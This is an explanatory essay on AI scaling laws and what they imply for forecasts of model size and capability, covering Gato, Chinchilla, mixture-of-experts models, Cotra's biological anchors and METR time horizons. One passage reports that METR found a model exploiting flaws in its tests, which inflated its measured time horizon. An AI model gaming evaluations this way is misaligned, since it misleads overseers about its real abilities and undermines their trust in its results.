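Gato is a transformer that DeepMind trained on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning pictures and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. The arm needs a new action 20 times a second, and Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) report in *A Generalist Agent* that they "purposely restricted Gato's size" to 1.18 billion parameters so that it could keep up. A larger model would probably have performed better, since performance rose with each increase in size, from 79 million to 364 million to 1.18 billion parameters, with the same amount of data.

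Memory speed can impose such a limit. Gato outputs an action one value at a time, and the arm's action has five values, so each run of the network must finish in less than 10 milliseconds. If each parameter takes two bytes, the chip has to read 2.4 gigabytes in that time, or about 240 gigabytes per second. A model ten times larger would need memory ten times faster.

Gato was trained on about 520 billion tokens, using 3.7 × 10^21 FLOPs. For a language model with that compute budget, the refitted Chinchilla law gives an optimal size of 5.4 billion parameters, 4.6 times Gato's. The comparison is rough because most of Gato's data was not text. A speed limit keeps the same cap on model size as the training budget grows, so all further compute has to go into training on more data, and the size exponent effectively falls to zero.

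Better engineering can raise the limit. *Robotic Manipulation is Vision-to-Geometry Mapping* (2026) lists response times of about 100 to 330 milliseconds for eight robot models, including 100 for a model called π0. *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* (2025) describes how to run π0 on 30 camera images per second with a single consumer graphics card, fast enough for a robot to grasp a falling pen in every trial. *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (2026) explains that other designs split the work between a part that interprets the scene and a part that controls the movements at high frequency. The first part can then be too large to run in the time available for a single movement.

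Speed still limits which models robots can use. In *From Tabletop to Walking Bot* (2026), a version of a model that reasoned about depth was too slow to control a four-legged robot, so a version without this reasoning controlled it instead. Power is also a limit. *EagleVLA* (2026) reports that a robot's battery lasts a sixth as long with a high-end graphics card as with a chip designed for onboard use. It is hard to say how much performance a developer should give up for speed, because existing tests reveal little about how delays affect a robot's success (*VLALagBench*, 2026).

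### How much of the gap between domains could these limits explain?

Data supply, running costs and speed limits explain almost none of the fiftyfold gap in optimal model size between driving and language. Baniodeh and colleagues compared driving models by their loss at equal training compute, so the small computers in Waymo's cars did not affect the result.

Even if returns to scale were identical in every domain, these limits could produce gaps that large between the models people build. The 33-billion-parameter model in the example above is 2.6 times smaller than the best model for its training compute. If running the model took 90% of total compute, it would be about 25 times smaller, although it would then need about 150 trillion training tokens. A speed limit can have an even larger effect. With a hundred times Gato's training compute, a robot model still restricted to 1.18 billion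 parameters would be almost 50 times smaller than the best language model for the same budget.

But running costs tend to narrow the gap that the 2021 explanation addressed. Developers have a strong reason to keep popular language models small because those models have many users, while a research system that plays board games has hardly any users. A data shortage doesn't explain the small game networks either, because AlphaZero generated its own games. Speed is the most plausible of the three explanations, since each move has a time limit. It could account for the factor of about eight left over from the comparison of AlphaZero with AlexNet, but confirming this would require evidence of how DeepMind chose the network's size.

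## How do assumed returns change forecasts of model size?

Forecasters have often predicted model size by extending a straight line through the parameter counts of past systems. This method works only if the size exponent stays the same, the largest experiments continue to cover the same mix of domains, and training compute keeps growing at a steady rate. The accepted exponent and the mix of domains have both changed since 2018, and straight-line extrapolations from that period now look wrong by orders of magnitude.

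### What the line assumes

If developers train models of the best size, N = kC^a, then over a year

growth of N = (growth of k) × (growth of C)^a

where growth is the factor by which a quantity multiplies in that year. The table applies three published exponents to the same increase in compute: the early estimate for language by Kaplan and colleagues (0.73), the later one by Hoffmann and colleagues (0.50), and the lowest value that Uslu and colleagues found for particle jets (0.22). The yearly rates assume that training compute grows fivefold a year, the figure that Hao and Merrill use.

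| Size exponent | Growth in best size with 10,000 times the compute | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 830 times | 3.2 times | 7 months |
| 0.50 | 100 times | 2.2 times | 10 months |
| 0.22 | 8 times | 1.4 times | 24 months |

If compute grows fivefold each year, it will increase 10,000-fold in less than six years. A forecaster who starts from a model with 1 billion parameters would expect 830 billion, 100 billion or 8 billion parameters by then, depending only on the exponent they assume.

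The mix of domains affects the forecast through k. At equal compute, the optimal driving model is about 50 times smaller than the optimal language model. Moving the largest experiments from language to driving would therefore cancel almost five years of growth in model size at an exponent of 0.50. A shift towards tasks where feedback comes late would probably matter less. If reinforcement learning took up 90% of training compute, the optimal model would be about three times smaller, which would cancel 16 months of that growth.

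### Faster growth after 2016 to 2018

In its 2021 dataset, Epoch AI found that model sizes had doubled every 18 to 24 months in all domains from 2000 until sometime between 2016 and 2018. Language models then grew much faster, with a doubling time that Epoch's article gives as 3 to 5 months in one place and 4 to 8 months in two others. One of these ranges may be left over from before Epoch corrected its graphs and revised its estimates. It made the corrections after a reader noticed that the graphing software had fitted curves to raw parameter counts, which let the few largest models determine the slope.

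The forecasts differ enormously after a few years. If model size grows from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters in mid-2021, doubling every 8 months gives 32 trillion parameters by mid-2026, while doubling every 3 months gives about 180 quadrillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, training the larger model would take nearly 7 trillion times as much compute as DeepMind used to train Gopher.

Epoch AI inferred from the acceleration that returns to scale "must have increased". The loss law doesn't support this, because the optimal model size grows faster with compute only if returns to data rise relative to returns to parameters. Better returns could still have contributed indirectly if they led companies to spend more on training, and a new design such as the transformer could have changed k. Epoch AI left open whether architecture or a change in researchers' attitudes had caused the growth.

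The fastest estimates of growth in model size are also hard to explain with any exponent. If compute grew fivefold a year, a doubling time of 8 months for model size implies a size exponent of 0.65, and a doubling time of 5 months implies slightly more than 1. But the size exponent, β/(α+β), is always below 1. So either the compute for language models grew much faster than fivefold a year, or developers were moving away from the best size. GPT-3 suggests that they were. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, the best size for its compute budget was about 53 billion parameters, less than a third of its actual size.

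### The largest experiments changed domain

A rival explanation does not assume that returns changed. As described earlier, the largest experiments moved from vision to games and then, around 2019, to language. Game systems had very few parameters for their compute, so the largest models jumped in size with the move to language, even though total compute had grown smoothly.

Suppose compute grows fivefold a year, the size exponent is 0.50 in every domain, and the best game model is 50 times smaller than the best language model. Over three years within one domain, the largest model grows 11-fold, doubling every 10 months. If the largest experiments move from games to language during those three years, the largest model grows 560-fold, doubling about every 4 months. Extending this faster trend for another three years would overestimate model size by a factor of 50, because the move can happen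 only once.

This accounts for a jump across all domains. Within language, where Epoch AI saw the acceleration, the same explanation depends on compute. Laboratories gave language models the budgets that had gone to games, so C for language rose much faster than C overall. If that is right, the jump should shrink or disappear when one plots the size of language models against training compute instead of the date.

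This account fits a delay reported by Villalobos and colleagues. Growth in model size sped up around 2018, but earlier work had found that growth in training compute sped up around 2015. They thought the delay might reflect new interest in language models, which have many parameters relative to their compute. The account fits vision less well, since AlexNet's success in 2012 produced no jump in model size. This may be because vision researchers kept using ImageNet, and a fixed set of images limits how large a useful network can be.

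The largest model can also depend on which domains are included. The biggest system in the 2021 dataset was a Facebook recommender with 12 trillion parameters, nearly 70 times as many as GPT-3. Earlier language systems such as Word2Vec were large because they used tables that grow with the vocabulary, and each input uses only a few entries in such a table.

### The parameter gap

A year later, Villalobos and colleagues repeated the analysis with 237 or 238 systems (their summary and their paper differ by one). They fitted exponential trends to several groups:

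| Period and group | Systems | Doubling time | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2018 | 109 | 40 months | 62% |
| 2018 to 2022, all | 129 | 4 months | 31% |
| 2018 to 2022, below 20 billion parameters | 102 | 8 months | 25% |
| 2018 to 2022, above 70 billion parameters | 27 | no trend | 0% |

Even for the slow early period, the estimated growth rate of model size depends on the start year. A trend line starting in 1952 gives a doubling time of 40 months, about twice Epoch AI's estimate for the years since 2000.

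The last two rows separate the systems on either side of what Villalobos and colleagues called the parameter gap, a scarcity of models with 20 to 70 billion parameters from 2020 onwards. To see whether chance could have produced the gap, they simulated 10,000 datasets in which sizes followed an exponential trend with random scatter. They put the probability of a gap this wide at about 1 in 100,000, which is too small for 10,000 simulations to measure directly. For language models alone, the probability was 2%.

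They preferred the engineering and competitive explanations described earlier, and found evidence against two others. Developers trained most models on both sides of the gap on chips that anyone could rent, which counts against the suggestion by Derek Jones, who first noticed the gap, that specially built computers become more cost-effective than ordinary cloud hardware above about 50 billion parameters. Large companies also published models below the gap, so unequal access to compute doesn't explain it either. The competitive explanation has a weakness too, because Word2Vec was also about ten times larger than earlier language models and no gap followed it.

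The forecast depends more on how one treats the gap than on any detail of the fit. The largest models of 2022 had about 2 trillion parameters. Growth at the single trend's rate would have brought that to about 8 quadrillion by 2026. If the large models formed a separate group with no trend, the forecast for 2026 was still about 2 trillion. These forecasts can be checked against open-weight models, whose sizes are public because anyone can download their parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), which introduced the largest such model of its time, gives a size of 2.8 trillion. The forecast of no growth was much more accurate for open-weight models.

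Villalobos and colleagues also expected that after a sudden jump in the largest model size, notable smaller models would stop competing on the same tasks, at least where scaling laws are reliable. This prediction did badly. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, had already beaten the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, and much smaller models soon overtook GPT-4.

### Models shrink after GPT-4

The new size exponent of 2022 changed how much developers should enlarge their models when they have more compute. For 100 times GPT-3's training compute, scaling up its 175 billion parameters with the old exponent of 0.73 gives 5 trillion parameters, while the refitted Chinchilla law gives about 560 billion. Part of this ninefold difference comes from the old exponent, and the rest from GPT-3 being too large for its compute. A forecaster who extrapolates from the latest model therefore also has to know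 whether that model was the right size.

In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) traced the growth of leading developers' models from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 two years later. GPT-4 followed in less than three years with about 1.8 trillion, though The Decoder notes that this figure comes from reports, not from OpenAI. If that trend had continued, models would have reached almost 10 trillion parameters by December 2024, but Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion.

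These estimates are based on speed and price. OpenAI ran GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at up to about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil compared these figures with a model of how fast and cheaply a chip can run networks of different sizes, and warned that the result for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two. Open-weight models provide firmer evidence. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion, did better than the original GPT-4 across a range of tests.

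Models shrank partly because of the new scaling law and partly because running costs rose with demand. Systems that write long chains of reasoning before answering raised those costs further. Erdil also pointed to distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. A company may release only the small model, so a dataset of public systems can miss the large one.

Synthetic data, text that another model writes for use in training, takes compute to produce, just as self-play did for AlphaZero. Each training token therefore requires more compute, so q rises in the notation used earlier. A developer can then use more total compute without training a larger model, even if the loss law stays the same.

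Erdil didn't expect models to keep shrinking, because the switch to the new scaling law could happen only once. He gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would be larger than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold in three years. By his calculation, existing chips could already run a model with 100 trillion parameters, but output would cost around $3,000 per million tokens. He guessed that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasons for longer.

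### Total and active parameters

The forecasts above use one number for model size, but a mixture-of-experts model needs two. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Memory depends on the total number of parameters, while compute per token depends on the active parameters, those used for a given token. Training compute C is therefore about six times the active parameters times the training tokens.

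Developers have published these sizes for large models:

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

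The figures for the last three come from *Kimi K2* (2025), Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) and the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Two later releases add little information. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, whose weights came out in November 2026, again has 2.8 trillion parameters. The documentation for Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* confirms a mixture-of-experts design but gives no parameter count.

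From Llama 3.1 to Kimi K3, total parameters grew almost sevenfold in two years while active parameters fell by nearly three-quarters. Kimi K3 uses fewer parameters per token than GPT-3 did in 2020. A forecast made from the two Kimi models alone would show both counts rising, because both roughly tripled between July 2025 and July 2026.

Whether a model looks too small or too large for its budget also depends on whether we count active or total parameters. Kimi K2's 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens imply about 3 × 10^24 FLOPs. For an ordinary language model with that budget, the refitted Chinchilla law gives about 170 billion parameters. Kimi K2 has about a fifth as many active parameters and six times as many in total. It trained on 484 tokens per active parameter, which looks extreme, but only 15.5 per total parameter, which is close to the usual rule.

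Whether N should be the total or active parameter count depends on the purpose. Only the active count matters for compute. But among open mixture-of-experts models, the total count explains 79% of the variation in how well they recall obscure facts, while the active count explains 51%. This fits Roberts and colleagues' finding that factual questions favour larger models.

Mixture-of-experts models already distorted size trends in the early datasets. Epoch AI warned in 2021 that these models reach high parameter counts with little training compute per parameter, and Villalobos and colleagues found that two of them, Switch and GShard, made the largest language models appear to shrink over time, when the trend without them was flat. The consultancy Omdia estimates that frontier models have grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021,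 according to BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as "small" models scale up* (2026). Such slow growth is plausible if the starting point is a mixture-of-experts model. Total size grew by about 9% a year from the 2-trillion-parameter systems of 2022 to Kimi K3. Measured from GPT-3 instead, it grew 16-fold in six years, or nearly 60% a year.

### How large are the closed models?

The leading closed models of 2025 and 2026 have no published sizes, so every figure for their size is an estimate. Open-weight models are a rough guide to how large they are. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. But two models of similar ability can differ greatly in size, so a short lag in capability doesn't show that closed models are only slightly larger.

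A newer way to estimate a model's size is to test how many obscure facts it knows. The number of facts a network can store is roughly proportional to its parameter count, and facts about obscure people or places can't be worked out from other knowledge. In 2026 a researcher scored 89 open-weight models on 1,400 questions about such facts, fitted a line between their scores and the logarithm of their size, and used the line to estimate the sizes of closed models. The first estimate for GPT-5.5 was 9.7 trillion parameters.

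Two other researchers then found that the scoring program had rounded negative scores up to zero, which raised small models' scores, and that about 9% of the questions had ambiguous or wrong answers. Correcting both faults lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Other defensible ways of scoring wrong answers give estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion for GPT-5.5, and from 6.4 to 41 trillion for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The method's inventor agreed that it can't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The estimates are compatible with anything from almost no growth since GPT-4 to more than twentyfold growth.

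The number of active parameters is just as hard to guess. Before Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights, its total parameter count and number of experts were already public, but an outside estimate of 50 billion active parameters was half the true figure.

### Extending a fit to 2 × 10^25 FLOPs

The best model size at large budgets remains uncertain, even for ordinary models with well-measured losses. Videau and colleagues fitted the additive loss law and their own law, in which parameters and data reinforce each other, to the same 404 training runs from the Farseer project, and extrapolated both fits to 2 × 10^25 FLOPs. They also estimated the best ratio of data to parameters without assuming any law, by finding the points where a 1% increase in size lowered the loss as much as a 1% increase in data.

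| | Additive law | Coupled law and direct estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per parameter | 380 | 20 to 40 |
| Best model size | 94 billion | 290 to 410 billion |
| Training tokens | 36 trillion | 8 to 12 trillion |

The sizes follow from C = 6ND and differ by a factor of three to four, even though the size exponents are close, about 0.49 for the additive law and 0.56 for the coupled one. If α and β are both about 1/3, a developer who trusted the wrong fit would get a reducible loss 7 to 11% above the minimum. A model of the optimal size would have reached the same loss with between a third and almost half less compute.

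Videau and colleagues describe the comparison as one order of magnitude beyond their data, but the extrapolation is much longer. The 404 runs end at 4.1 × 10^21 FLOPs, and the target is nearly 5,000 times larger. Seven larger runs, which they held back to test the laws, used at most about 7 × 10^22 FLOPs. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the disagreement at frontier scale at 100-fold instead of tenfold.

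The direct estimates on this dataset favour the coupled law, but they are also extrapolations at the target budget. On Videau and colleagues' own runs, the coupled law implies a size exponent of about 0.46, not 0.56. They warn that the rules for setting learning rate and batch size can shift the apparent best ratio, so two careful laboratories could reach different forecasts from similar text.

A close fit to the available data does little to ensure that a forecast for larger models will be accurate. Metz, in *On the Difficulty of Extrapolation with NN Scaling*, chose a learning rate for three small image classifiers and then trained wider ones at the same rate. The loss fell along a nearly perfect line as the width increased more than a hundredfold, but a network a little over ten times wider than the largest on the line did far worse than predicted. Metz then ran 432 trials with 12 widths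 and 12 learning rates, and found that wider networks need smaller learning rates, which the first set of results had not revealed. With a suitable rate, the large network came close to the original line.

### What to extrapolate instead

A forecaster is better off starting with training compute, because parameter counts also depend on scaling laws, prices and design. Epoch AI does this when it projects how many notable models will exceed various compute thresholds, using a model based on investment and how developers divide their compute. The forecaster can then estimate the best model size from the projected compute, given a stated exponent and domain.

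Forecasts of model size also need assumptions about compute growth. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Leading laboratories have expanded faster by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Epoch AI points out that they can't keep outpacing the supply once they hold most of it, and that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

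If training compute grows between 2.5-fold and fivefold a year for four years, it will rise by a factor of 39 to 625. These are the resulting increases in the best size for a fixed domain and design:

| Size exponent | Compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 times | 13 times |
| 0.5 | 6 times | 25 times |
| 0.6 | 9 times | 48 times |

Uncertainty about compute matters about as much here as uncertainty about the exponent. The factors apply to the best model size for training, so a forecaster still has to adjust for the cost of running the model and specify whether the forecast counts total or active parameters. The largest model and the typical model also need separate forecasts. A line fitted to record-setting models forecasts the size of the largest one, but a single early outlier can change its slope, so the forecast needs to include a wide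 range of plausible slopes.

People usually forecast model size to predict what future models will be able to do, but size is a poor proxy for capability. Scientific American reported that the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024. The 2022 figure is too high, because Chinchilla scored 67.6% that year with 70 billion parameters, but even from Chinchilla the reduction is 18-fold in two years. It is more direct to extrapolate measured capability. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

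## How do assumed returns change forecasts of AI capability?

A forecast of AI capability depends on returns at three steps. More compute lowers the loss, a lower loss lets a model complete more tasks, and better task performance lets people get more useful work out of the model. Returns can be poor at one step and good at the next.

### From compute to useful work

The loss laws cover only the step from compute to loss. In the earlier example, with α and β both at 1/3, reducible loss is proportional to compute to the power −1/6, so halving it takes 64 times the compute.

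Researchers have not agreed on a law relating loss to ability. Information theory offers one possible link. The reducible loss is the average evidence per token that would let an ideal judge tell human text from the model's. If the reducible loss halves, the judge needs about twice as much text to reach the same confidence. By this measure, a model that can pass for a human writer over twice as much text needs 64 times the compute.

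Some forecasters start from a language model's loss. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* uses scaling laws to project when language models will predict text at roughly human level. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* also derives a compute requirement from scaling laws, then combines it with projections of investment, hardware prices and algorithms. But in most tasks, many departures from human text are harmless and a few cause failure. For example, an odd adjective in a computer program's comments is harmless, but one wrong character in its code can stop it from running.

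Test results are only an indirect measure of how well AI can do useful work. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its test tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score.

### A forecast anchored to the brain

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, avoided the loss altogether and took the size of the model from the human brain. The aim was to estimate the compute needed to train a "transformative" model, which Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains as one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The formula is

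training compute = F × H × K·P^s

where F is the model's operations per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, P is the number of parameters, and K·P^s is the number of data points. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a person processes in one second. Cotra filled in the formula in four steps.

1. **Operations per second.** Cotra put the brain at about 10^15 operations per second and allowed ten times more for the model, so F is about 10^16.
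2. **Parameters.** Typical networks use 1 to 100 operations per parameter in each pass, and 0.1 to 10 passes per second would match human speed. Cotra divided F by about 30 to get 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
3. **Data points.** The scaling evidence available in 2020 suggested K = 1,700 and s = 0.8, which gives about 650 trillion data points.
4. **Horizon length.** Each data point lasts as long as it takes to tell whether a change made the model better or worse. Cotra considered anything from one second to many years plausible and called this the biggest source of uncertainty.

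A complex task, in this formula, is one where feedback comes late. Late feedback multiplies the compute but leaves the model size unchanged, because the size comes from the brain. These are Cotra's median estimates, with the weights that Epoch AI's summary lists:

| Horizon | Range | Middle value | Training compute (FLOPs) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10^31 | 15% |
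| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10^38 | 20% |

The medians come from wide probability distributions, so they differ from the product of the central values, which is about 2 × 10^32 for the short horizon. The remaining weight went to estimates based on the genome, a human lifetime and all of evolution, and to the possibility that all of these were too low.

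### Why feedback might have to be slow

Cotra thought a transformative model would probably need to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Ordinary training is far less efficient. OpenAI's Dota 2 system practised for the equivalent of 7,000 years, while professional players need a few. Cotra's best guess was that a model would have to learn how to learn, as animals did over many generations. Each comparison of how well two models learn might then take months or years of experience.

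Cotra also gave reasons for expecting shorter horizons. People can reward a model for steps that usually lead to good results, and a model can build a long chain of reasoning from short steps it has already learned. The Dota 2 system beat strong players with a horizon of about two minutes, because its fast combat made up for mediocre long-term strategy.

Most real tasks mix short and long horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the proportions. If 1% of the data points last a year and the rest are very short, the average is almost four days. Cotra also tried a version in which a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. With a share of 20%, the effective horizon is 4.4 years, and with 80% it is 15 minutes.

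In the formula, compute is exactly proportional to the horizon. This may be too pessimistic for short horizons, because in Hilton and colleagues' digit game, making the horizon 256 times longer required only about four times the compute.

### The size exponent moves the answer too

Cotra's s is another way of writing the size exponent. If data grows as P^s, compute grows as P^(1+s), so the size exponent is 1/(1+s), or 0.56 when s is 0.8. Keeping the model at 3 × 10^14 parameters and the horizon at 32 seconds gives these results:

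| Size exponent | Data points | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 5 trillion | 1.5 × 10^30 |
| 0.56 | 650 trillion | 2 × 10^32 |
| 0.50 | 6,000 trillion | 2 × 10^33 |

The top row scales up from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and the bottom row assumes 20 data points per parameter. Replacing the 2020 exponent for language with the 2022 one raises the compute more than a thousandfold, about as much as moving from the middle of the short-horizon range to the middle of the medium-horizon range.

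The later date is an odd result, because Hoffmann and colleagues had found a way to train equally good models with less compute. It arises because Cotra fixed the model's size. If performance is fixed instead, the better training method brings the date forward. A reader of *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra's 2022 revision, argued that the brain may be larger than the best size for its compute. An animal can get more data only by living longer or processing information faster, so evolution may have favoured extra size. An artificial model with plenty of data could then match the brain with fewer parameters.

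### What Cotra revised, and what went wrong

The 2020 forecast gave a median date of about 2050. Cotra moved it to about 2040 in 2022, mainly because automating AI research now seemed enough to transform the world. This might not require a model that learns new skills as efficiently as a person, which made short horizons more plausible. Cotra had also underestimated, by nearly a factor of ten, how much compute a dollar bought in 2020.

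A larger error was in the forecast's estimate of algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed for a given result. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the forecast with Epoch AI's later data and finds that Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices but assumed algorithmic gains of about 30% a year, when the later figure was about 200%. Effective compute, which multiplies actual compute by these gains, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the forecast 3.6-fold. Over five years, that is a difference of about 230-fold.

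Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from image classifiers. The compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, and Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the measured rate varies by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. A rate measured in one domain is therefore a poor predictor of the rate in another. AlexNet's task was easy by 2020, so researchers had already made most of the simple improvements.

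Astral Codex Ten argues that the choice of horizon mattered much less, because the extremes roughly cancel out and an estimate from horizons of hours to days alone gives nearly the same date. That is true of the average, but the choice still matters to anyone who favors a particular horizon. Forecasts that require 10^31 and 10^38 FLOPs differ by almost 13 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, and still by 7 years at 10.7-fold annual growth.

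### How long a task can agents complete?

By 2026, forecasters could use measured task lengths instead of guesses about the brain. The original AI Futures Model, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), used METR's measurements to set the effective compute needed for an AI that could take over a leading company's coding.

METR pays skilled people to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A complex task here means one that takes a person a long time. The agent usually finishes a task several times faster than a person does.

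GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a time horizon of 50 minutes, according to a review of METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later.

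In January 2026, Cotra had predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March that already looked too low, and the new guess was over 100 hours. The forecast depends on which part of the trend one extends from Opus 4.5:

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 16 hours |
| Since 2024 | 4 months | 43 hours |
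| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Recent measurements are very noisy. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, only 31 of which take people eight hours or more. Of the 19 software engineering tasks above eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once in six attempts and four every time. METR had timed people on only five of those 19 tasks and estimated how long the rest would take. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

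Cheating also makes capability harder to measure. In June, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

### Did agents need long horizons?

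METR's time horizon measures how hard a task is for people, while Cotra's figure measures how much experience each piece of feedback requires. A model with a 12-hour time horizon therefore needn't have learned from 12-hour episodes. Comparing the two figures shows whether a model can learn long tasks mostly from feedback on short episodes.

So far the short-horizon view seems to hold for software. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOPs in 2023. If compute then grew fourfold a year and algorithms had improved threefold a year since 2020, the largest models of early 2026 had used the equivalent of about 10^30 FLOPs with 2020 methods. That is a tenth of Cotra's median for short horizons and 1/30,000 of the median for medium horizons, yet agents could already complete many tasks that take people hours. The comparison favors the short-horizon view, since Cotra's figures were for a transformative model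 and these agents had not transformed the economy.

In 2020, Cotra described the possibility that predicting what comes next teaches a model most of the concepts it needs, so that other skills take little extra training. Pretraining followed by reinforcement learning roughly fits that description, so late rewards increase the compute needed for only a small part of training.

*METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts that this growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. At that ratio, a developer can increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold while raising total compute by only about a third. Once reinforcement learning takes up half the total, its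 compute can't keep growing much faster than total compute.

The quality of feedback also matters. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the time horizon is around 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's suite, compared with an expected gap of about four times. An agent can test its own work on such tasks and correct mistakes before they accumulate. Developers can also easily create training rewards for them, so it is unclear from the gap whether feedback helps more during training or during the task.

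Long tasks may also be less of a barrier than their length suggests. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully split the work of debugging one failed test, but a team can divide a month-long project into parts and do them in parallel. If agents can reliably complete 80-hour tasks, some could manage a project while others do the parts. Cotra doubts this will work fully, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

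If time horizons depend on compute, a slowdown in compute growth would slow their growth too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) proposes that the two growth rates are proportional, based on OpenAI's spending on research compute and its models' time horizons from 2018 to 2025. On that assumption, if compute growth fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, time horizons that had doubled every 7 months would double every 12. Over four years, they would grow 15-fold instead of 116-fold. The evidence is thin, because the growth rates of any two quantities that grow exponentially will appear proportional in this way, whether or not one causes the other.

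### The argument that returns are poor

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that people have mistaken predictable returns for good ones. In the 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. If accuracy is defined as 1 divided by the loss, compute has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy, so halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Similarly, in OpenAI's results for its o1 model, each equal gain in accuracy on maths problems required several times more compute than the last.

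Ord adds that better algorithms don't change this. By the estimates he uses, they cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, but the exponent stays the same.

The figure of a million is much larger than the 64 calculated earlier mostly because it is for halving the total loss, not just the reducible part. The 2020 law has no irreducible loss, so its exponent of 0.05 describes the total loss, including the part that no model can remove, while the exponent of 1/6 describes only the reducible part. If the reducible loss had an exponent of 0.05, halving it would also take a million times the compute, but the later fits for language don't support an exponent that low. A curve of total loss has to flatten as it approaches its floor, even when the reducible part keeps falling at the same rate, so the bend in Hoffmann and colleagues' loss curve is not necessarily a sign of even worse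 scaling, although Ord treats it as one.

Small changes in loss can also accompany large changes in ability. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. With an exponent of 1/6, each step roughly halved the reducible loss. For a model at Chinchilla's level, halving the reducible loss lowers the total loss by only 4%, from 1.98 to 1.90. Yet Ord himself describes each new GPT model as a very perceptible leap.

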